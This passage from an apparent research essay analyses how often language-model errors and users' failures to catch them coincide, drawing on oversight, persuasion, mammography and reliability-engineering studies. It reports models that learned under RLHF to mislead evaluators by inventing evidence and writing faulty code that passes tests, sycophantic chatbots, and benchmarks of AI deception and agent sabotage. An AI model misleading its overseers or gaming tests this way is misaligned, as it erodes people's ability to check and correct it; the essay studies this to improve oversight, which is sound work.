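If the two failures were independent, both would occur on 20% × 40% = 8% of questions. They occur together on 14%, so the excess joint error is 6 percentage points. Phi is 0.06 ÷ √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 0.31. The excess estimates the covariance between the error rate and the miss rate across questions. Because the two halves of each pair come from different people, it leaves out links through an individual user, such as a mistaken belief that affects both how she words her question and how she reacts to the answer.

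A phi of 0.31 is about half the maximum possible in this table, 0.61. Phi can equal 1 only if the two failures always occur on the same questions, but here one occurs on 200 questions and the other on 400, so at least 200 questions must have the second failure without the first. If the model erred on only 1% of questions and the overall miss rate stayed at 40%, phi could not exceed 0.12 even if users accepted all of the model's errors. An accurate model may therefore have a lower phi than an inaccurate one even though users catch a smaller share of its errors. Evaluators who compare models should report the excess joint error and the two separate rates along with phi.

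### Planted errors hide the link

An accurate model makes few errors for users to miss, so many researchers add errors deliberately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists how earlier studies did this. In one, Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into a model's answers on quizzes, article summaries and trip plans.

The main problem is that experimenters tend to spread planted errors evenly across questions. In the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot gave a wrong answer to each question for about half of the participants, whether the question was easy or hard. An error rate that is the same on every question cannot be correlated with the miss rate, so the design removes the covariance that makes the product rule fail. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, users missed 45% of the evenly planted errors but 76.7% of the model's natural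 errors.

An evaluator who has kept the results for each question can correct for this by weighting each question's miss rate by how often the model gets that question wrong, which brings the 45% back to 76.7%. But this corrects only for which questions the errors are on. Planted errors may also be more or less convincing than natural ones, and the weighting doesn't correct for that.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) told a language model which side of a reasoning question to argue. Some of the wrong positions were difficult to defend coherently, which probably made those errors easier to catch. Yazan and colleagues chose the most common misleading answer in search results, which probably made their errors harder to catch. They had planned to use only questions that real models had answered incorrectly on a public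 comparison site, but newer models could by then answer most of them, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves.

Natural errors may also look stranger than the ones researchers invent. In an experiment with 901 people, *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found that participants were more willing to take advice that contradicted them if the machine's errors resembled typical human errors. People could therefore miss a planted error modelled on a common human mistake more often than they miss the model's own errors.

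The number of planted errors matters too, because people may become warier as they see more of them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less after seeing more errors. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use of the tool significantly more than errors on hard ones.

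Feedback seems to make people warier. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, people relied 67% of the time on an assistant that had always been right and 21% of the time on one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and an assistant's record of errors made no reliable difference. An experiment that plants errors in half its answers and then reveals them will probably underestimate the miss rate for a product that errs 5% of the time.

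Researchers can avoid planting errors by choosing questions that the model gets wrong on its own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two leading answers made them much more accurate where its answer was right but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Because these were the questions where the AI was least sure, the result may not apply to its confident mistakes.

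### The closest existing measurements

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well people spotted models' natural errors before and after the models were trained on approval. The usual form of such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and weren't told whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

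| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers, so it affected only one of the two failures and was not a common cause in this experiment. It still raised joint failure by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6, because the miss rate rose by that factor while the error rate stayed nearly the same. A developer who kept using the old miss rate would underestimate joint failure by at least a third.

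Wen and colleagues calculated these miss rates only on questions that both versions got wrong. The increase therefore shows that the wrong answers became more convincing, not that training fixed the obvious errors and left the persuasive ones. The trained reading model invented better evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote for it. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

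The size of the effect may not carry over to current chatbots. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators judged answers under a time limit instead of using them for their own purposes. In the reading task, each question had only two options, so someone guessing would have approved about half of the wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern. After RLHF, the share of answers given a perfect rating rose sharply to more than 80%, and misleading language such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims became more common. The paper measured satisfaction and wording but not whether people accepted particular errors.

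In political persuasion, one feature of a model's answers seems to affect both how accurate and how persuasive they are. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk to models that argued for a political position, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
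|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade best | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

The first two changes made models more persuasive and less accurate. The third made them more accurate without a detectable change in persuasiveness, so persuasiveness and accuracy don't always move in opposite directions.

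A likely explanation is the number of claims the model makes. Instructing models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it also cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o. False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. An instruction to fabricate information increased inaccuracy but not persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. This is the screening off that Reichenbach's principle predicts if the number of claims is a common cause of inaccuracy and persuasion.

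But the study measured changes in political attitude, and someone can change her mind because of the true claims in a conversation and ignore the false ones, so the study has no miss rate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the same limit. It compared how far AI and competitive debaters, including world champions, changed people's attitudes.

A trait can also raise acceptance without being related to accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined AI explanations that teams used to answer questions. Explanations that showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were more likely to accompany a right answer, but people relied more on surface signals such as quotations. Such a signal could be a common cause only if it predicted errors as well as acceptance. Anyone with paired records can check this by testing each feature of the answers against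 both outcomes.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a trait like warmth. Its 31 participants each spoke to two AI financial advisers, one extroverted and one conscientious, and after each set of conversations ranked four shares by how much they wanted to invest in them. The average correlation between their rankings and an expert's was 0.12 after talking to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after talking to the conscientious one. Yet participants rated their intention to use the extroverted adviser again at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one.

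The paper concludes that people trusted the adviser that gave worse advice, but the evidence is thin both that they trusted it more and that its advice was worse. Emotional trust was significantly higher only among participants whose preferences both advisers had understood well. Among all participants, the ratings were nearly the same, at 5.15 and 5.04. The paper does not report a significant difference between the two correlations either. However, the extroverted adviser does seem to have stressed the good points of investments and overlooked serious drawbacks.

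The rankings also combine the two failures. A poor ranking could mean that the adviser said something false and the participant believed it, or that the advice was sound and the participant ignored it. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need to mark each piece of advice as right or wrong and record whether the participant followed it.

Bo and colleagues did something like this in their programming experiment. Before it began, they tested the two chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception. A language model acting as judge rated the sycophantic chatbot more accurate on 23% of them and the other chatbot more accurate on 68%. On 80 questions without a misconception, the two were about equally accurate. They then classified each stretch of a student's work by whether the chatbot's advice was helpful and whether the student followed it, which gives the four combinations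 in the table.

This study's design is the closest of these to what is needed, but only 24 students took part. It also made the chatbot sycophantic in both what it said and how it said it, so it cannot show whether students followed bad advice because of the agreeable wording or because the advice matched what they already thought.

### An experiment that separates content from style

An evaluator can separate these effects by varying which model wrote the content and what style it appears in. Answers from a neutral model and a warm model would each be shown in both a neutral and a warm style, giving four combinations. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with natural errors, though its parts exist.

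1. Train two versions of a model on the same conversations, one with the replies rewritten to be warm and one with them unchanged. This deals with the objection by Shi and colleagues that retraining alone may cause the extra errors.
2. Ask both versions the same questions, drawn from real use, and score the answers before any user sees them. Some questions should include a feeling or a mistaken belief. Shi and colleagues have built a test, EmoFact, that puts factual questions into sad, angry, happy or desperate messages.
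3. Rewrite every answer in both styles, including answers that are already in the right style, so that all of them go through the same process. Have people who don't know the purpose check that the claims, the length and the stated confidence have not changed.
4. Assign users at random to a style, show them answers from both versions, and record what they do with each answer.

The neutral rewrite must keep any agreement with a mistaken user, because that agreement is part of the content. If the warm model replies that coughing can help during a heart attack, the rewrite has to make the same claim, but it can drop the sympathy for the user's fear, which is part of the style.

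Researchers can measure the effect on errors by comparing the two models' answers before users see them, and the effect on acceptance by comparing how often users accept the same wrong answers in each style. The experiment also shows whether the two effects interact. For example, the warm model's mistakes may tend to match what users already believe, and a warm style may make such mistakes especially convincing.

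The next table gives illustrative figures for planning. They are not a forecast, because the increases come from separate studies and the starting rates, a 10% error rate and a 40% miss rate, are invented. Adding the average increase in the Oxford study raises the error rate to 17.4%, and adding the quiz's increase of 0.72 in log-odds raises the miss rate to 57.8%. The last column shows how many answers each combination needs for an 80% chance of detecting its difference in joint failure from the first row at the usual 5% significance level.

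| Content from | Style | Error rate | Miss rate | Joint failure | Answers needed per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | Neutral | 10.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% | |
| Neutral model | Warm | 10.0% | 57.8% | 5.8% | about 2,300 |
| Warm model | Neutral | 17.4% | 40.0% | 7.0% | about 925 |
| Warm model | Warm | 17.4% | 57.8% | 10.1% | about 275 |

The formula behind the last column, with j₁ and j₂ as the two joint failure rates, is:

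answers per combination = 7.85 × [j₁(1 − j₁) + j₂(1 − j₂)] ÷ (j₁ − j₂)²

Comparing only the first and last rows is therefore fairly easy, but it would show only that the warm chatbot is more harmful, not why. The middle rows also show what to expect if one effect is absent. If Shi and colleagues are right that retraining causes the extra errors, the two retrained versions will have the same error rate and only the style will matter. If warmth has no effect on what people do, as in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only the content will matter.

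Joint failure in the last row is 6.1 points higher than in the first. The style alone adds 1.8 points and the content alone adds 3.0. The other 1.3 points arise because the style also raises the miss rate on the additional errors (7.4% × 17.8%). These 1.3 points would appear even if the warm style raised the miss rate equally for both models' errors. To find a true interaction, the evaluator has to check whether the style raises the miss rate more for the warm model's errors than for the neutral model's. If the interaction is as large as the style effect, detecting it takes about four times as many answers as detecting the style effect.

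Ordinary usage logs are a poor substitute for this experiment. Suppose a company gives half its users the first combination and half the last, then pools the data. The average error rate is 13.7% and the average miss rate is 48.9%, so the joint failure rate would be 6.7% if the two failures were independent. The true rate is 7.0%, and phi is about 0.02. Warmth has more than doubled joint failure among the users who received it, but someone looking only at phi would conclude that the failures were practically independent.

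The figure of 275 is too low for a real study. The 0.72 increase in log-odds applies to a particular person and question, and users in the quiz differed widely in how readily they agreed with wrong answers. If the study's users varied as much, the average miss rate would rise from 40% to about 53%, not 57.8%, and the first comparison would need about 350 answers per combination.

Repeated answers from the same people also provide less information than the same number of answers from different people. In the quiz, differences between users accounted for about five times as much variation in agreement with wrong answers as differences between questions. Recruiting more users is therefore better than asking each one more questions. An exact repeat of the quiz, with 199 participants, would have only about a 59% chance of finding a significant effect, even if the true effect were as large as the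 estimate. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 330 participants. The experiment would also need many more than six questions, or its results might reflect the peculiarities of a few.

The evaluator can save effort by showing users a higher share of wrong answers than the model normally produces. With a 10% error rate, nine out of ten answers can't be used to measure the miss rate. Because she has already scored every answer, she can choose a sample in which, say, 30% are the model's own errors, then weight the results back to the true error rate. This keeps the errors on the questions where the model makes them. She should not reveal the correct answers until the end, since users who learn how often they have been misled may become more careful than they would be with the real product.

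## Separate shared difficulty from the effect of seeing the model's answer

When a user accepts a wrong answer, the model may have misled her, or she might have made the same mistake without it. Records of accepted errors don't separate the two cases, because everyone in them has seen the model's answer. An evaluator also needs *blind* answers, from people who tried the same questions without seeing the model's answer.

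### How strangers come to fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when separately written versions of a program can be expected to fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers, each writing a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on it. Engineers often call θ the *difficulty function*.

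Take two of the programs at random. Their authors never met, so on any one input the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule predicts a joint error rate equal to the squared mean, and the variance is the excess. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. Under these assumptions, separately written programs therefore fail together more often than the product rule predicts whenever difficulty varies between inputs.

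The excess can be large even when failures are rare. Suppose the programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If each input makes 1% of programs fail, two programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If instead a tenth of the inputs each make 10% of programs fail and the rest cause no failures, the average is still 1%, but two programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs, ten times as often.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the excess is the covariance of the two functions, as in the earlier formula for error and miss rates. A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If programs from one method fail only on one tenth of the inputs, and programs from the other fail only on a different tenth, the two never fail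 together. The paper shows that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely, and that in theory such programs can fail together less often than independent programs would.

A person and a language model are more like two programmers using different methods than two using the same method. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether their errors should overlap, so evaluators have to measure the overlap.

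### Mammograms read with and without a computer

Strigini and colleagues adapted the theory to a reader who sees a program's output before deciding whether an X-ray shows cancer. For each class of cases, they define t as the reader's miss rate when the program has failed minus her miss rate when it has succeeded. If t is 0, her success does not depend on the program's. If t is 1, she is right exactly when the program is. Her overall miss rate is then:

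mean miss rate when the program succeeds + (program's mean failure rate × mean t) + covariance(program's failure rate, t)

In the paper's imagined clinic, these three terms are 16.6%, 0.9% and 1.4%, which add up to the 18.9% miss rate given earlier. The covariance is positive because the program fails most often on difficult cases, where its failures also change t the most.

Strigini and colleagues warn that a high t may only reflect differences in difficulty within a class, not the program's influence on readers. Their figures can illustrate this. On difficult cancers, the program fails 41% of the time, and readers miss 90% of cancers after a failure and 40% after a success, so t is 0.5. Now suppose that the program always fails on 41 of every 100 difficult cancers and never on the other 59. If readers ignore the program completely but find the 41 harder, missing 90% of them and 40% of the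 59, every figure stays the same.

Having people read the same films without the program's marks can distinguish these explanations. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) first showed 20 readers 60 sets of films with the program's marks. Thirty sets contained cancer, and the researchers had deliberately included 20 cancers that the program had missed. Readers found only 52% of the cancers. The marks might have misled them, or the films might have been unusually hard, so the researchers showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers, who found 68%.

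| What the program had done with the cancer | Found by readers who saw its marks | Found by blind readers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% | −25 points |

Much of the link between the program's failures and the readers' came from difficulty. Readers who did not see the program's marks found 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly and only 46% of those it had left unmarked, a gap of 44 percentage points that the marks could not have caused. Among readers who saw the marks, the gap was 60 points. The additional 16 points are a rough estimate of how much the absence of marks misled readers.

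The estimate is rough because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random. Readers who saw the marks found fewer cancers even where the marks were correct, and bad marks can't explain that. They also recalled fewer healthy patients for further tests. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, either because they already were before the study or because working with the program made them so. This reluctance could account for 9 points of the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers.

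Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. After the researchers removed six such cases, readers who saw the marks found 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers who did not see them found 54%, so a large difference remained. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the usual proportion of cancers, when it had missed about twice that.

A program can also influence individual decisions without changing average performance. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers examined 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without the program, which had no significant effect on how many cancers they detected. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They used the readings made without the program to score each cancer's difficulty (the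 share of readers who missed it) and each reader's skill (how well she told cancers from healthy cases).

When using the program, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. The program had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, so it gave readers less help with the cancers they found harder to detect. Good readers may also have dismissed signs they would otherwise have acted on because the program hadn't marked them.

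The harm to skilled readers is the less certain of these results. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after seeing where the effects lay. They also selected the six readers for their performance without the program, then used the same readings as the baseline. People selected for an unusually good result tend to do worse next time, whether or not they use a program. The six readers' detection rate on the difficult cancers fell from 40% without the program to about 26% with it, while the other readers' rate without it was 29%. The way the six were selected could therefore explain much of the fall. The researchers doubt this because skill and the share of cancers found were not significantly correlated, but 89 baseline decisions from six people are too few to rule it out.

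### Blind and assisted answers from 416 people

The best modern evidence comes from Shi and colleagues' study of AI oversight, which also supplied the correlation of 0.41 cited earlier. (This is a different group from the Shi and colleagues who trained warm models.) In the oversight study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight tests of skills useful for supervising AI, such as spotting deception in a conversation or deciding whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

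In the blind condition, people answered without seeing the model's answer. They were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working separately, was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22.0% of items, 9.0 percentage points more than the 13.0% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors (phi) is about 0.39. The published phi of 0.41 covers only the 3,163 items that the researchers held back for testing.

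Their errors still differed in useful ways. On one set of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. On reports from an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet wrongly saw deception in 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, while people made the same mistake on only 2 that Sonnet judged correctly.

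Shi and colleagues then gave other people help from a model. In one method, Top-N, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, without marking its top choice. In the other, iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. This method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a test of cultural knowledge Gemini filled in 96% of the answers.

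Overall human accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with delegation. But on items that Sonnet got wrong in its separate test, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Top-N, and on items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with delegation. On items the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with delegation. For Top-N, the gain added 65.3% × 7.3 = 4.8 points to overall accuracy, and the loss removed 34.7% × 16.1 = 5.6 points. For delegation, the gain added 63.4% × 11.5 = 7.3 points, and the loss removed 36.6% × 14.4 = 5.3 points.

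The published rates are enough to calculate how far the errors overlapped in each condition:

| Condition and model | Model wrong | People wrong | Both wrong | Product rule | Excess joint error | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, Sonnet | 34.7% | 37.5% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 9.0 points | 0.39 |
| Top-N, Sonnet | 34.7% | 38.3% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 14.3 points | 0.62 |
| Blind, Gemini | 36.6% | 37.5% | 23.4% | 13.7% | 9.7 points | 0.41 |
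| Delegation, Gemini | 36.6% | 35.5% | 28.6% | 13.0% | 15.6 points | 0.68 |

If Sonnet's help caused the difference between the first two rows, about 9 of the 14 points come from shared difficulty and about 5 from seeing Sonnet's suggestions. In that case, most of the joint errors would have happened without that help. On items that Sonnet got wrong, 63.3% of blind answers were wrong, compared with 79.4% of assisted ones.

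Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as "observational condition comparisons, not identified causal effects". They ran the conditions as separate online studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. Each method also used a different model, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

Still, the pattern looks more like the model's influence than a difference between groups. A group of less able people would have done worse on both kinds of item, but the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. In one of the insider-trading cases, for example, all three blind raters correctly judged the agent's message honest. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the blind raters. The researchers picked this case because the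 two groups disagreed completely, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

The calculation may even understate the influence, because it compares people's answers with the model's answers from a separate test rather than with the suggestions people saw. On two of the eight tests, the model could search the web when tested alone but not when assisting people. It may have misled people on items that count as model successes in the table, which would make the measured overlap smaller.

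The blind condition may not have been completely blind either. Only one of the tests told people not to use outside help, and nobody knows how many looked things up. If some of them asked a chatbot, part of the 9-point excess comes from seeing a model's answer.

### A study with a weaker link

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used an earlier collection of 1,886 items and a different model, GPT-5-mini. On the 952 test items in its main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people were right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, compared with 12.7% for Sonnet in the later study.

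Human and model errors were probably less alike than in the later study, although that result makes them look more alike. If the 8.9% applies to those 952 items, both were wrong on 22.2%, compared with the 15.6% expected if their errors were independent. The excess is 6.6 points, and phi is about 0.29. People corrected few of the model's errors mainly because people themselves were wrong half the time. The share of errors that people could correct depends on their accuracy as well as on how much their errors overlap with the model's, so it is a poor measure of dependence by itself.

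Combining tests of very different difficulty accounts for about 3.5 points of this 6.6-point excess. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, people were wrong 87.5% of the time and the model 80.7%. On a test of hidden motives in conversations, each was wrong less than 20% of the time. Humanity's Last Exam alone accounts for about half of those 3.5 points, so adding or removing one very hard test can change phi considerably even when the people and the model stay the same.

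Assistance was also less harmful in the experiment described earlier than in Shi and colleagues' study, which found a large fall in accuracy on items the model got wrong. In the earlier experiment, seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that blind accuracy in the earlier experiment was only 28.4%, so people had few right answers to give up. Both studies suggest that help from a model improves people's answers mostly where the model was already right.

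### What a correlation of 0.41 does to an audit

Radpour multiplied a person's miss rate of 20% by an AI auditor's 30% to estimate that both would miss 6% of laboratory hazards. The definition of phi gives the rate for any correlation:

P(both miss) = 0.2 × 0.3 + phi × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7)

With phi at 0.41, the result is the 13.5% given earlier (6% + 7.5%), which is more than twice what the product rule predicts but still clearly below the person's 20%. The auditor would prevent about a third of the accidents that start with a human oversight, compared with the 70% expected if their errors were independent.

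Phi does not always carry over well between tasks with different error rates. The *odds ratio*, another measure of association, compares the odds that a person errs when the model is wrong with the odds when it is right. In the blind comparison with Sonnet it is about 5.6, and applying that to the laboratory gives 12.3%, so the choice of measure makes little difference to the conclusion. Both calculations assume that people's and models' errors overlap on laboratory hazards about as much as they did on these tests, which nobody has checked. The 0.41 describes the combined answer of three people. One person's errors include more random slips and would probably correlate less with the model's.

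This assumes that the person searches for hazards before looking at the AI's list. If she looked at the list first, and her misses then overlapped with the AI's as strongly as in the Top-N condition (a phi of 0.62), she and the AI would miss the same 17.4% of hazards. The second check would add little, even though she still missed only 20% of hazards and the AI only 30%.

### A procedure for splitting the dependence

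To measure how much hard questions, seeing the model's answer, and a warm tone each contribute to a joint failure rate, an evaluator needs to randomly assign people to three groups that answer the same questions. One group answers without seeing the model's answer, one sees it in a neutral style, and one sees the same answer in a warm style.

1. Collect the blind answers first, from several people per question, and forbid outside help. Using separate people is safer than asking everyone for a first answer before showing them the model's. Shi and colleagues suggest that a first answer might itself protect people from bad advice, in which case ordinary users, who don't give one, would look more careful than they are.
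2. Calculate the excess joint error between the blind answers and the model's. This is the part of the dependence that exists without any influence.
3. Compare the three groups question by question, separately for questions the model got right and wrong.
4. Calculate the excess again for each group that saw an answer. Any increase over the blind figure estimates what seeing the answer added, and the difference between the two styles estimates what warmth added.

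For step 3 she can use a regression that gives every question and every person a separate baseline:

log-odds of a wrong final answer = question + person + a × seen + b × (seen × model wrong) + c × warm + d × (warm × model wrong)

Here "seen" is 1 for people who saw the model's answer, "warm" is 1 if that answer was warm, and "model wrong" is 1 if it was wrong. The question term accounts for difficulty. The effect of seeing a wrong neutral answer is a + b, and warmth adds c + d to it. If warmth makes people accept every answer more readily, c will be negative, because accepting right answers prevents mistakes.

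Suppose, hypothetically, that on the questions a model gets wrong, 40% of users err without seeing its answer, 55% err after a neutral answer and 65% err after a warm one. Warmth then adds 10 percentage points, but comparing warm answers with no answer would put its effect at 25. Making the chatbot neutral would prevent only 10 of every 65 errors that users make after warm answers. To prevent the other 55, the developer would have to make the model more accurate or give people some other way to check.

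The evaluator should also record which wrong answer people gave. If the model gets a date wrong and a user who hasn't seen its answer names a different wrong year, she has made a different mistake and might have noticed the conflict had she seen the model's answer. Yes-or-no questions, including whether to recall a patient, have only one possible wrong answer, so this distinction doesn't apply to them.

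Small differences in how the groups are handled can create false effects. On one test, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven blind answers per question and about three assisted ones. Assistance looked harmful because a vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three. On another test, their software discarded 25.8% of the blind answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the delegation answers, and this error produced most of the apparent benefit of delegation on that test. They corrected both problems before publishing.

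Where blind answers are too expensive to collect for every question, expert estimates of difficulty may substitute for them. In the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, six experienced readers guessed how many of their colleagues would recall each patient with cancer. Their guesses correlated at 0.84 with the number of blind readers who recalled that patient.

### Adjusting too little or too much

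An evaluator without blind answers may try to control for difficulty by grouping questions by topic or by test. The blind data from Shi and colleagues show how badly this can work. The table uses their results for Sonnet on the held-out test items, and the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test | Sonnet wrong | Blind people wrong | Both wrong | Excess joint error |
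|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bench (deception) | 53.4% | 53.1% | 38.5% | 10.1 points |
| BBEH-Safety (reasoning) | 50.8% | 60.1% | 39.5% | 9.0 points |
| CulturalBench (cultural facts) | 27.2% | 29.0% | 16.3% | 8.4 points |
| SafeAgentBench (unsafe household tasks) | 21.7% | 15.3% | 11.7% | 8.4 points |
| FACTS (factual search) | 18.8% | 19.6% | 8.8% | 5.1 points |
| Attune (preferred replies) | 46.6% | 53.9% | 29.6% | 4.5 points |
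| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | 31.1% | 39.0% | 15.1% | 3.0 points |
| Diff-Aware (bias) | 15.5% | 62.1% | 8.6% | −1.0 points |
| All | 33.0% | 35.4% | 20.9% | 9.2 points |

Within the tests, the average excess, weighted by the number of items, is 7.5 points, so grouping by test removes less than a fifth of the 9.2 points. Most of the overlap comes from differences between questions within the same test. Someone who treated the grouping as a full adjustment for difficulty would attribute the other 7.5 points to the model's influence on people, even though they had not seen its answers.

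Scoring each question separately is better, but a score based on only a few people is unreliable. If half of all people get a question wrong, three people will all get it right one time in eight and all get it wrong one time in eight, so a quarter of such questions will look trivial or impossible. Adjusting for these scores removes only part of the effect of difficulty, and an observational study will attribute the rest to seeing the model's answer. Randomly assigning who sees the answer avoids this problem, because both groups face the same questions and the evaluator doesn't need a difficulty score to estimate the effect of seeing it.

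The opposite mistake is to adjust for something that the model's answer has changed. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 100 equally difficult questions, each of which 40% of users get wrong when blind to the model's answer. An evaluator shows users 50 of the answers in a warm style and 50 in a neutral style, and users accept 80% of the warm answers and 40% of the neutral ones. If she scores difficulty by how many of these users went wrong, the questions with warm answers will look harder. Comparing only questions with equal scores will then hide the effect of warmth, because the scores already include it. If she instead scores difficulty by the blind users' errors, all 100 questions will have the same score, and she will see the full 40-point effect.

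Holding the model's errors fixed can also exclude some of the harm. If warmth makes a model wrong on more questions, a comparison restricted to questions that both versions got wrong will show only how warmth affects whether users accept wrong answers. That comparison is right for a miss rate, but an estimate of total harm must also include the extra errors.

Mistakes in the answer key can look like shared difficulty. Suppose a person and a model each judge 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, it will mark both of them wrong on any of those that they both answer correctly. They will both be marked wrong on 7.0% of all questions, but the product of their measured error rates will be only 5.3%. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a test's labels to be correct, which would allow an effect of this size. In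 one item from SHADE-Arena, people who saw the model's suggestions had apparently followed it in wrongly calling an AI agent suspicious, but when the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had leaked data, as the model had described.

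## Estimate the joint failure rate with common-cause methods

Nuclear power plants have backup pumps, valves and generators, but a backup is little use if whatever disables the main equipment disables it too. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure* and have several methods for estimating how often it happens. Evaluators can use some of these methods to estimate how often a model and its user fail together, but most rely on assumptions about equipment that don't hold for people reading a chatbot's answers.

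### The beta factor

The simplest method covers two identical components, such as a pair of pumps. Let Q be the probability that a given pump fails when needed, and let b, the *beta factor*, be the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting both pumps. The remaining failures are independent, so:

P(both fail) = bQ + [(1 − b)Q]²

If Q and b are both 0.1, the result is 1% + 0.81% = 1.81%, whereas the product rule gives 1%. The shared cause matters more when failures are rarer. If Q is 0.001 and b is still 0.1, both pumps fail together about 100 times as often as the product rule predicts.

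The formula assumes that the components are interchangeable. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a common-cause group as components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A model and its user differ in these ways and fail at different rates. Suppose the model errs on 10% of questions, users miss 40% of errors, and a shared cause produces both failures on 1% of questions. That cause accounts for 10% of the model's errors but only 2.5% of the users' misses, so no single value of b fits both.

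An evaluator can replace b with c, the share of questions on which the shared cause produces both failures. If p is the error rate and q is the miss rate, the joint failure rate is about c + (p − c)(q − c), or 4.5% in this example. But she can't observe c directly and would have to infer it from the joint failure rate, which is what the formula is supposed to estimate.

The beta factor also assumes that failures are rare, but misses often aren't. If Q is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 59.8%. That is lower than the 64% expected from independent failures, even though a cause that disables both components should raise the joint rate.

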